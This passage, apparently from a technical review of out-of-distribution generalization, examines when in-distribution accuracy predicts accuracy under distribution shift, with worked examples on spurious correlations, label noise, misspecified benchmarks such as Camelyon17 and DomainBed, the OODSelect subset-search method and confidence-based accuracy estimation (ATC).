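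The test set may add to the scatter. Its 85,054 patches come from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share tissue, stain and scanner, so a model that handles one slide badly can get thousands of patches wrong. If the patches were independent, random sampling would change a model's accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point either way.

Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, using only airplanes and cats. For each test set, they picked a few images from each class and made altered copies until they had 10,000. The models' accuracies were widely scattered with one or two originals per class, but the linear relationship returned with hundreds, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the relationship much less. R² was still 0.89 with only two original training images per class. Repeated material in the test set could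 therefore explain part of the scatter on Camelyon17, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

### Near-copies in the ID test set

With iWildCam, the problem was in the ID score. The dataset's automatic cameras often take pictures in bursts, so several frames may show the same animal in the same place. The first version of the benchmark divided each training camera's pictures at random between the training set and the ID test set. Some ID test images therefore had near-copies in the training set, and a network could label them correctly by remembering the copies.

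A later version divides the pictures by date, which keeps each burst on one side of the split. Both versions measure OOD accuracy the same way.

Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation with the random split than with the split by date. Pretrained networks formed an almost vertical line because their ID scores were bunched at the high end while their OOD scores varied widely. The two experiments also differed in image resolution and some training settings, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. The newer version still has some near-copies, especially pictures of empty scenes that one camera took at similar times of day.

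Camelyon17 may have a similar weakness. Its ID test patches come from the same 30 slides as its training patches, so a high ID score doesn't even show that a model can classify patches from a new slide from a hospital it was trained on.

### When OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises

A spurious correlation is one possible reason a better ID score would go with a worse OOD score. It is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can fail or reverse elsewhere. Near-copies can make ID accuracy uninformative, but they don't explain this inverse relationship.

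Suppose that 95% of the ducks in a dataset are on water and 95% of the hens are on grass, and that the shifted photographs reverse this. A classifier that looks only at the background is 95% accurate on ID images and 5% accurate on OOD images. Another looks only at the bird and is 85% accurate on both. Mixtures of the two fall on a downward line:

| Share of images judged by background (%) | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
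|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 85 |
| 25 | 87.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 90 | 45 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 |

Each one-point gain in ID accuracy comes with an eight-point loss in OOD accuracy. Standard training would lead a model to rely on the background because doing so gives fewer errors on the training images.

It was less clear whether higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy on real data. In a large study of fine-tuned networks, Wenzel and colleagues had found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines at low OOD accuracy and clouds with no trend, but no downward lines. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reported downward trends on Camelyon17.

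They began with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. For each network, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer from a random start. They used ten new seeds and trained for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

Because these models had very similar ID accuracies, Teney and colleagues also used a method that deliberately makes classifiers differ. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together, with this loss:

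loss = classification loss + 10 × sum over images and pairs (i, j) of ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network extracts from an image. The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) measures how much a small change in each feature changes copy i's highest class score. For a linear layer, this is the list of weights for the copy's chosen class. If two copies rely on the same features, their gradients point in similar directions and the product is large, which raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the copies to use different features while still fitting the labels. This method produced another 24,000 models.

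Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten original networks separately. When networks were trained in the standard way, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. This pattern appeared in nearly all the plots, but the range of ID accuracies was so narrow that it is sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. The deliberately varied models covered a much wider range, which made the downward trend obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell.

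This is worse than what Andreassen and colleagues found during fine-tuning, where effective robustness fell but OOD accuracy kept rising. It could also explain why early stopping based on ID data raised R² in Miller and colleagues' experiment, since stopping may end training before OOD accuracy falls. Neither study tests that explanation.

### Why earlier studies could miss it

Teney and colleagues made the downward trend disappear by plotting fewer of their own models. When they kept only the standard models with ten passes of training and put all ten original networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The large differences in OOD accuracy between the original networks hid the smaller trend within each one.

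Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. A researcher who keeps only the version of each model with the best ID score discards every version with a lower ID score and a higher OOD score before looking for a trade-off. Teney and colleagues cite a study that tuned every method for ID accuracy, got ID scores of 98% to 99%, and reported no correlation.

Testing more architectures may not help, because different architectures can still learn similar features. But this criticism applies less to Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where models trained for different lengths of time also fell on the line.

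Teney and colleagues also looked for trade-offs on five other datasets, without the method that makes classifiers differ. They used standard training and some common variants, such as balancing the classes, and recorded accuracy after every pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers | Choose one of 172 subject categories in another period | Clear trade-off |
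| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart when the typical backgrounds are swapped | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Clearer trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
| Yearbook portraits | Classify people as male or female in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission in another period | Mostly rising |

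Teney and colleagues report the inverse pattern, to some extent, in four of the five datasets, but only two of the five contain images. The reversal in Waterbirds is there by design, and the usual score is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, not average OOD accuracy. The trade-off on the yearbook portraits is small. The evidence for a strong downward trend on real images therefore comes mainly from Camelyon17. Other researchers have found downward trends by selecting particular subsets of images, which raises a separate question about how people choose test sets.

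Teney and colleagues also prove that one extra feature can create a trade-off between ID and OOD error in linear regression. In their model, each spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. Adding such a feature always lowers the average squared error on ID data, but raises it on OOD data if the amount of noise changes enough.

A downward line shows a trade-off among the trained models, but a better method may still improve both ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, methods that use extra knowledge about the tissue images have achieved higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

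### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues describe how wrong labels in the training data can also make the line slope down. Their theory concerns linear classifiers. A few signal features determine the correct label, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random amount to the nuisance features only, so it could not hurt a classifier that ignored them.

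Now take a classifier with weights w that gives nonzero weight to n of the nuisance features. Let νᵢ be the average amount that the shift adds to feature i. The theorem requires three conditions, in which τ, M and γ are positive numbers:

- The n weights are neither very small nor very large: τ ≤ |wᵢ| ≤ M.
- On average, the shift pushes against the weights: −(sum of wᵢνᵢ) / (sum of |wᵢ|) ≥ γ, with both sums over the n features.
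- The classifier's positive answers have small margins: w·x ≤ τγn for every image x with a positive total.

The theorem also assumes that the shifts in different features are independent and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let C be the largest positive total w·x. Then for any image with a positive total,

P( the shift reverses the answer ) ≥ 1 − exp( −n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²) )

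For example, suppose n = 100, every weight has size 0.1, γ = 0.25, C = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. Each nuisance feature then lowers the classifier's total by 0.025 on average, so together they lower it by an average of 2.5, enough to turn a total of 1.5 negative. The formula gives a probability of at least 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If the classifier used only 50 nuisance features, the average reduction would be 1.25, so the third condition would fail and the theorem would give no guarantee.

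Wrong training labels can make a classifier use many nuisance features. The signal features of a mislabelled training image point to the correct label, so the classifier can reproduce the wrong label only by using irrelevant details of that image. A classifier with zero training error has done this for every mislabelled image. This may have little effect on ID accuracy, because the nuisance features of a new ID image have no consistent direction and their effects largely cancel. A shift that moves many of these features in a harmful direction can reduce accuracy much more.

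More training data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found this in a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, after flipping 20% of the training labels. OOD accuracy fell because larger training sets also contained more wrong labels for the classifier to fit. When all the labels were correct, larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy.

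However, the simulated shift was unusually harmful because Sanyal and colleagues calculated it from the trained classifier's weights, moving each nuisance feature in the direction that would hurt that classifier. This is closer to an adversarial perturbation than to a change of hospital. If the directions in the example above were random, the 100 pushes would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.25 instead of 2.5. The same kind of cancellation keeps classifiers near a rising line in Miller and colleagues' Theorem 1.

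Sanyal and colleagues also varied the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction. With wrong labels, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy was negative at angles below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. They argue, correctly, that a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights. But in many dimensions a random shift will be nearly perpendicular, and its small component along the weights may not be enough to change the model's prediction.

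They also tested the idea on images, starting with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, in colours partly linked to the label. They trained networks to classify whether each digit was less than five, until the networks fitted every training label. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few labels were wrong, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

The second test used satellite images and about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Sanyal and colleagues paired each type of object with certain regions of the world, so that 90% of the training images followed the pairing. They also added label noise with probability 0.5. The OOD images came from a later period and did not have the added pairing.

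| Added label noise | Networks fitted every training label | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | No | Positive, but weaker than without noise |

Without the link between region and label, the noisy data gave almost no correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. The negative correlation in this experiment therefore required wrong labels, a spurious link between region and label, and networks that memorised the training set.

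These experiments show that the mechanism can affect real networks, but the added noise was extreme. On Miller and colleagues' satellite images, without the added noise and pairing, models fell close to a line on which accuracy on the shifted images rose with ID accuracy. The experiments are most relevant to datasets labeled automatically or collected from the web with little checking, where wrong labels and spurious correlations are both more likely.

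### Models that answer questions about images

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model instead takes an image and text, such as a question, and answers in words. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness on MMRobustBench, a benchmark that applies 14 corruptions to seven sets of questions. Erol gives no correlation coefficient, list of models or definition of robustness, so this second-hand result is hard to interpret.

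The definition of robustness matters because accuracy can correlate weakly with robustness even when clean accuracy and accuracy on changed images follow a perfect linear trend. Suppose that every model loses exactly ten points of accuracy when the images are blurred. Clean accuracy then predicts accuracy on blurred images perfectly, but a study that defines robustness as a small loss would find no relation between accuracy and robustness, because the loss is the same for every model.

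In the *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), corruptions lowered accuracy by 6% to 24%, with shot noise and zoom blur doing the most damage. LLaVA-13B had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest average error under most corruptions, but ViLT lost the smallest share of its accuracy. The paper concludes that better accuracy does not necessarily mean more robustness. As its clean accuracy suggests, LLaVA-13B would still usually give the most correct answers on corrupted images.

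Erol's own experiment is too small to settle the matter. It tested a compressed 7-billion-parameter model and a 500-million-parameter model on 100 images that both had originally got right. Blur lowered each model's accuracy by three points, although the larger model was 7.8 points more accurate on one of the two clean test sets. Without compression, the larger model lost no accuracy, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lost four points.

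The choice of corruptions and questions also affects the result. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes resizing and geometric changes as well as the usual noise, blur and weather. Its later version, which tested 15 models on 49 types of distortion, found that some mild changes, such as slight blur or turning the image upside down, can lower accuracy more than distortions that look much worse to a person. An average over corruptions that look severe could therefore miss changes that lower these models' accuracy more.

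Corruption can raise accuracy. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sui, Li and colleagues tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes turned wrong answers into right ones while making the models' probabilities for the answer options less reliable. But the researchers selected questions on which corruption changed the models' predictions, so these reversals are probably less common in ordinary use.

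These studies give good reason to measure more than clean accuracy, but they don't show that clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted inputs in vision-language models. A better test would plot the two accuracies for many models on the same questions, one corruption at a time.

### Warning signs before deployment

In several of these cases, models that score equally well on the ID test rely on different features, and the shift affects those features differently. For example, one tumour detector may have learned the shape of cancer cells and another the colours of three hospitals' stains. ImageNet-A is different because its bend comes mainly from how people selected the images.

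Developers can check for some of these problems before they have any data from the place where a system will be used, starting with the ID test set. If it shares slides, patients or bursts of photographs with the training set, its score may partly reflect memorization. Putting all the images from each slide, patient or burst in the same set gives a more useful score. The number of separate slides or cameras matters more than the number of images, since ten slides are a small sample of a hospital's work even if they supply 85,000 patches.

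Another check is to leave one hospital or camera out of training and test many models on its images, including models trained with different seeds and for different lengths of time. If models with the same ID accuracy differ widely in accuracy on those images, ID accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them. Plotting each training run separately shows whether OOD accuracy peaks and then falls. Several held-out hospitals are better than one, because the next hospital may differ from any single one in other ways.

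When some training labels are known to be wrong, a model that fits all of them deserves suspicion. In Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment, ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted images were positively related among networks that stopped training earlier, had stronger regularisation or were too small to memorise all the labels. Developers who can identify a likely spurious feature can also vary it directly, as Miller and colleagues did with stain colours. If a small change in colour reverses many diagnoses, high accuracy at the original hospitals is little reason to trust the detector elsewhere.

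## Whether benchmark choice and averaging hide failures

Strong downward trends like those on Camelyon17 are uncommon in published results, and researchers have often concluded from this that models rarely rely on spurious correlations or that doing so does little harm. They reason that relying on a spurious correlation raises a model's ID accuracy and lowers its OOD accuracy. If this were common and harmful, the models with the best ID accuracy would often do badly after a shift, but on many benchmarks the two accuracies rise together.

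Two papers dispute this conclusion. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks contain no shift that could expose the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the harm is present in some benchmarks, but that averaging over the whole test set hides it.

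### Cows on grass

The shift in the ducks and hens example reversed the usual backgrounds, but a shift can also weaken a spurious correlation without reversing it. Suppose 95% of the training photographs show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the other 5% have the backgrounds swapped. Network A uses only the animal's shape and is right on 85% of photographs, whatever the background. Network B uses both shape and background, and is right on 95% of photographs with the usual background and 45% of those with the unusual background.

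| Test set | Images with the usual background (%) | Network A (%) | Network B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 95 | 85 | 92.5 |
| OOD, similar region | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| OOD, zoo | 50 | 85 | 70 |
| OOD, backgrounds mostly swapped | 10 | 85 | 50 |

On the photographs from a similar region, B is still more accurate than A, so in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together. But B misclassifies more than half of the cows on sand. A is more accurate than B overall only when fewer than 80% of the images have the usual background.

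The same thing can happen in medicine. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the misspecification paper, describes a dataset of chest images used to detect collapsed lungs. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on similar data but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

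### Test sets that keep the link

The case for ignoring spurious correlations also draws on results from domain generalization, which studies how models trained on data from some sources perform on data from others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, a collection called DomainBed. Carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best specialised methods, including ones meant to make models ignore unstable features.

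Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest that the tests may be at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the OOD data. Removing the spurious correlations doesn't improve a model's score on such a benchmark. The photographs from a similar region are a misspecified benchmark, because a developer who used them to choose between A and B would choose B.

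A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is reliable only if the spurious correlation either reverses in the out-of-distribution data or has a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio there. The signal-to-noise ratio is how much a feature differs between the classes, relative to its random variation.

A small calculation shows why weakening can be enough. Take two classes, +1 and −1, and two features, shape and background. In the training data each feature equals the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shift multiplies the background's signal by ρ and leaves its noise alone. A classifier that uses only shape has a probit accuracy of 1 on both test sets. One that adds the two features together has

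ID: (1 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and OOD: (1 + ρ)/√2

Using the background raises ID accuracy from 84% to 92%, but it lowers OOD accuracy whenever (1 + ρ)/√2 is below 1, or ρ is below about 0.41. In that range, the background is still informative about the label, but its noise lowers accuracy more than its remaining signal raises it.

This also gives the intuition for the claim that a well-specified benchmark can't have a rising line. If a classifier that uses the background has higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy than one that doesn't, no rising curve can pass through both. Miller and colleagues' correlation property has to hold for every model in a family, so one clear pair like this violates it.

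In practice, though, researchers judge the line by the correlation across whatever models they have tested, which is a weaker standard. Suppose the cow example had a third network that used only shape, but used it badly, and was right 60% of the time everywhere. On the zoo photographs, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across the three networks would be 0.65, even though this test set penalises B for using the background. More weak networks would raise it further. A strong upward trend is therefore a reason to suspect that a benchmark is misspecified, but not proof. A tight line can even come from broken models. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) found that R² rose because many income classifiers gave everyone the same answer, so their points clustered together.

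### Which datasets pass

Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, is built so that the strong link between colour and label flips between environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports experiments on three versions, labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, where the sign gives the direction of the link. The baseline algorithms had high accuracy on the two positive versions and poor accuracy on the negative one, so a benchmark with only positive versions would not have shown this failure. Adding a +70% version left a large gap between worst-case and typical accuracy, while adding a −80% version made the gap much smaller.

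*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that change the link between a feature and the label, as in Colored MNIST, from "diversity shift", in which the new data contain features that the training data lacked. Research had concentrated on diversity shift, and most datasets in the field test it. For example, a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches faces new textures and outlines, but the change doesn't make a background cue point to the wrong animal.

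Several popular image datasets fail the upward-trend test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations between ordinary and OOD accuracy of 0.81 on PACS, where the OOD images are sketches; 0.95 on VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs; and 0.89 on Terra Incognita, where the OOD images come from a wildlife camera at a new location. Stanford HAI reports that the misspecification study reached the same conclusion about many datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark suite.

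Whether a benchmark counts as misspecified depends on the models tested as well as the images, and different studies of Camelyon17 would lead to different answers. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two held-out hospitals. Miller and colleagues' R² of 0.40 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.63, and Teney and colleagues found downward trends.

Research on text models independently supports the misspecification argument. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared question-answering models' scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests with direct measurements of their reliance on known shortcuts. Some OOD datasets were worse guides to shortcut reliance than a simple in-distribution (ID) test, partly because the ID and OOD datasets shared the same shortcuts, as the argument predicts.

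### Eighty images up, twenty down

A test set's average accuracy may hide harmful shifts that the set contains. For example, 100 OOD images might fall into two groups, with better networks doing better on one group and worse on the other.

| Network | ID accuracy (%) | Right among the 80 images | Right among the 20 images | Right among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Middle | 80 | 56 | 12 | 68 |
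| Strong | 90 | 64 | 8 | 72 |

The total rises by four images at each step, so a plot of the totals alone would put the three networks on a rising line. It would not show that the strong network gets half as many of the 20 images right as the weak one.

In real test sets nobody has marked the 20 images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for them:

1. Train many different models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
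2. Run every model on every OOD image and record a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and give every OOD image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until the models with the best ID accuracy have the lowest accuracy on the heavily weighted images.

With r for the correlation across models and both accuracies on the probit scale, the quantity to minimise is

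r( ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images ) + λ × ( S − sum of the weights )²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The weights are needed because there are far too many possible subsets to try one by one.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. For the image datasets, these ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the models' order and so is less affected by a few extreme models.

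| Dataset | Subset size (share of OOD data) | r, all OOD data | r, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
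| Terra Incognita | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the chest X-rays, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation for these subsets is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative r there.

In the most striking case, models learned from four public collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy over all 71,433 images, but on a subset of 30,000 they tended to have lower OOD accuracy, with a correlation of −0.99.

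The researchers compared the 55,000-image subset with the full set. About the same share had no abnormality (39% against 38%), so the algorithm had not just picked out one class. But the subset differed in sex, race, the presence of support devices and a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. The paper concludes that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

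This part of the evidence is weak. With so many images, even a small difference in make-up will be statistically significant. The paper puts the pleural category at 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The 68% figure can't be right if 39% of the subset has no abnormality, because the two add up to 107%. A more direct test would plot the models' accuracy on all the patients with pleural conditions.

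### Chance and wrong labels

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one even in noise, because the better models will get some of the thousands of images wrong by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of their models to select images, 20% to choose settings and the held-out 20% to measure the negative correlations in the table. If an image had been selected by luck, the held-out models would not be expected to show the same pattern of errors on it.

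Similar networks could still share accidental quirks, so the researchers also grouped networks by architecture family, such as ResNets and vision transformers, then selected images with some families and tested on others. On the chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random subsets kept the upward trend, as did many subsets of the OOD images furthest from the ID images in CLIP's features. This suggests that OODSelect selects for something more specific than unusual appearance.

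Mislabelled images are harder to rule out, because they would affect held-out models too. If an X-ray of a healthy chest is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. As a check, the researchers took the images that the most models got wrong and found correlations near zero. They infer that OODSelect isn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images.

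The check is weaker than it looks because if every model gets every one of these images wrong, all the accuracies are zero and no correlation can be calculated. In larger sets of hard images, where accuracies can vary, the correlation was sometimes clearly negative, at −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays and −0.51 for 500 patches from hospital 5.

Another of their results is better evidence against wrong labels as the explanation. They tested vision-language models zero-shot on the selected images, and the models that did better on in-distribution data also did better on these images, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every image dataset. Mislabelling would have lowered these correlations too, because a good model of any kind should tend to disagree with a wrong label. The researchers warn against interpreting this result as robustness, since neither set of images is in-distribution for models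 that never trained on the task.

Subsets of different sizes, selected separately, overlapped more than chance would produce, so the algorithm tends to pick the same images, but this doesn't show what those images have in common. In Terra Incognita, the researchers show examples of selected bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the bobcats left out are centred and in daylight. Descriptions generated by a language model were less convincing. For PACS, whose OOD images are all sketches, the model suggested "extreme weather conditions". The researchers say that this method gave inconsistent results, and that some of the features models rely on may be impossible to describe in words.

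### How many images are really affected

The size of a subset can mislead, because many of its images may not favour any network. In the invented example, suppose that whenever a weaker network gets one of the 80 images right, every stronger network does too. All three are then right on the same 48 and wrong on the same 16. OODSelect could add these 64 images to the 20 and still keep the downward trend. The resulting subset has 84 images, of which the networks get 64, 60 and 56 right.

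That is a perfect negative correlation on 84% of the test set. But if the weak network also gets right the eight of the 20 images that the strong network gets right, then only eight images in the whole set are ones the weak network gets right and the strong one gets wrong. The real subsets may also include many images on which stronger networks do no worse than weaker ones, and the correlation alone can't show how many.

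In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the authors, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. At most, this describes a model's average over a subset. It doesn't mean that three quarters of patients would get a better diagnosis from another model. Finding out how many would requires comparing the models' answers image by image, and the table of ones and zeros that OODSelect builds already contains the data for that comparison.

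### When the average is the right measure

Defenders of the linear trend can accept all of this and still recommend the model with the best ID accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the view that a correlation is not spurious if it keeps helping on the whole OOD set. Many systems will process the average mixture of cases. If the 100 images are a fair sample of next year's patients and a hospital can install only one network, the strong network will give eight more correct answers than the weak one.

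Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that some misleading links, such as the one between gender and occupation, are widespread in society. Training and test data collected from that society will both contain the link, so a model that uses it will look robust while failing on people who don't fit the pattern. This is a good reason to report results by group, but it doesn't show that the model with the higher average is the wrong choice for everyone. How to weigh eight extra errors in one group against 16 fewer in another is partly an ethical question.

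If the hospital can recognise the 20 cases in advance, it can avoid the trade-off by sending them to the weak network and the rest to the strong one, and get 80 right instead of 72. To do this, someone has to be able to describe the subset without knowing the labels, so the selected images need to have something recognisable in common.

The dispute over misspecified benchmarks is about how often real shifts weaken or reverse the links that models use. Existing benchmarks can't settle this because they aren't a random sample of the places where people use classifiers. Stanford HAI reports a recommendation that researchers prioritize benchmarks without an upward trend. This makes sense for testing methods meant to remove spurious correlations, but a collection chosen this way would make harmful shifts look common, just as selection may make them look rare in the present collection.

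A developer can ask which links are likely to change in a particular deployment. For example, a hospital that buys a collapsed-lung detector can test it on patients without chest tubes. OODSelect is less suited to this because it needs correct labels for the new hospital's images and hundreds of models to compare.

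## Other ways to predict accuracy on shifted data

On shifts like Camelyon17, ID accuracy poorly predicts which model will do best. Even where ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line, finding the line takes labelled images from the new setting, and for tumour detection that means paying pathologists to examine slides. Researchers have therefore developed predictors that need no OOD labels. Some use unlabelled images from the new setting, which a hospital has as soon as it starts scanning. Others use only ID data, so a developer can apply them before knowing where the model will be used.

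Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, distinguish estimating one model's accuracy on many test sets from ranking many models on one test set. In-distribution (ID) accuracy can't help with the first task, because a model's ID accuracy stays the same whichever shifted images it is tested on. It often ranks models very well, so a new ranking method is mainly useful if it works where ID accuracy doesn't.

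### What unlabelled images leave open

Suppose that half the animals in the ID data are cats and half are dogs, and that 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs have pointed ears. A classifier that answers "cat" when it detects pointed ears and "dog" otherwise is 80% accurate. In a new set of unlabelled photographs, 84% of the animals have pointed ears, up from 60%. How accurate is the classifier on the new photographs?

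Pointed ears may have become more common but remained as good a sign of a cat as before, which is called covariate shift. Then 75% of the animals with pointed ears are still cats, 87.5% of the others are still dogs, and the classifier is 77% accurate. Or cats and dogs may look the same as before but 90% of the animals are now cats, which is called label shift. Then the classifier is 88% accurate. The photographs and the classifier's answers could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can determine whether the accuracy is 77% or 88%.

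*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Even someone who knows the full distributions of the original labelled data and the unlabelled OOD images can work out an arbitrary classifier's OOD accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label for each OOD image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the classification problem. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, even if unstated.

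According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods commonly assume covariate shift. Importance weighting is the most direct such method. It weights each labelled ID image by the frequency of such images in the new data divided by their frequency in the ID data, and then calculates the weighted accuracy. In the example, animals with pointed ears get a weight of 84/60, or 1.4, and the others get 16/40, or 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 77%, which is correct for covariate shift but 11 points too low for label shift.

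### Counting confident answers

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of OOD accuracy is the average confidence on the new images, but networks tend to be overconfident on shifted data. Garg and colleagues instead use a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Run the classifier on labelled ID images that it did not train on, and record its accuracy and its confidence on each image.
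2. Find the threshold for which the share of images above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled OOD images. The share above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.

If the classifier gets eight of ten in-distribution (ID) images right, the threshold goes between the eighth and ninth highest confidences. If 60% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images have confidences above that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 60%. Some images above the threshold can be misclassified, as long as an equal number below it are classified correctly. The method assumes that this balance still holds after the shift.

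Garg and colleagues often got better results by replacing confidence with negative entropy, which uses all the probabilities. They also rescaled the probabilities beforehand so that confidence matched accuracy on ID data. The table shows the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy for DenseNet-121.

| Shift | Average confidence (points) | ATC with entropy (points) |
|---|---|---|
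| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 17 groups of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last three rows use broad categories built from ImageNet classes. With "new kinds", the categories stay the same but their members change. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. ATC was still better than average confidence on new kinds, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large to rely on when deciding whether a system is safe to use.

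Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can cope with a spurious correlation for a linear classifier with two features, one that always indicates the right label and one that usually does. When the features agree, the classifier is right and confident. All its errors, and all its answers below the threshold, come from images where the features conflict. If a shift makes conflicts three times as common, errors and low-confidence answers both triple, so the old threshold still gives the right accuracy. The guarantee fails if the shift also changes the images within these two groups, not just how common each group is. For instance, ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature no longer reaches its highest values.

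### Agreement between networks

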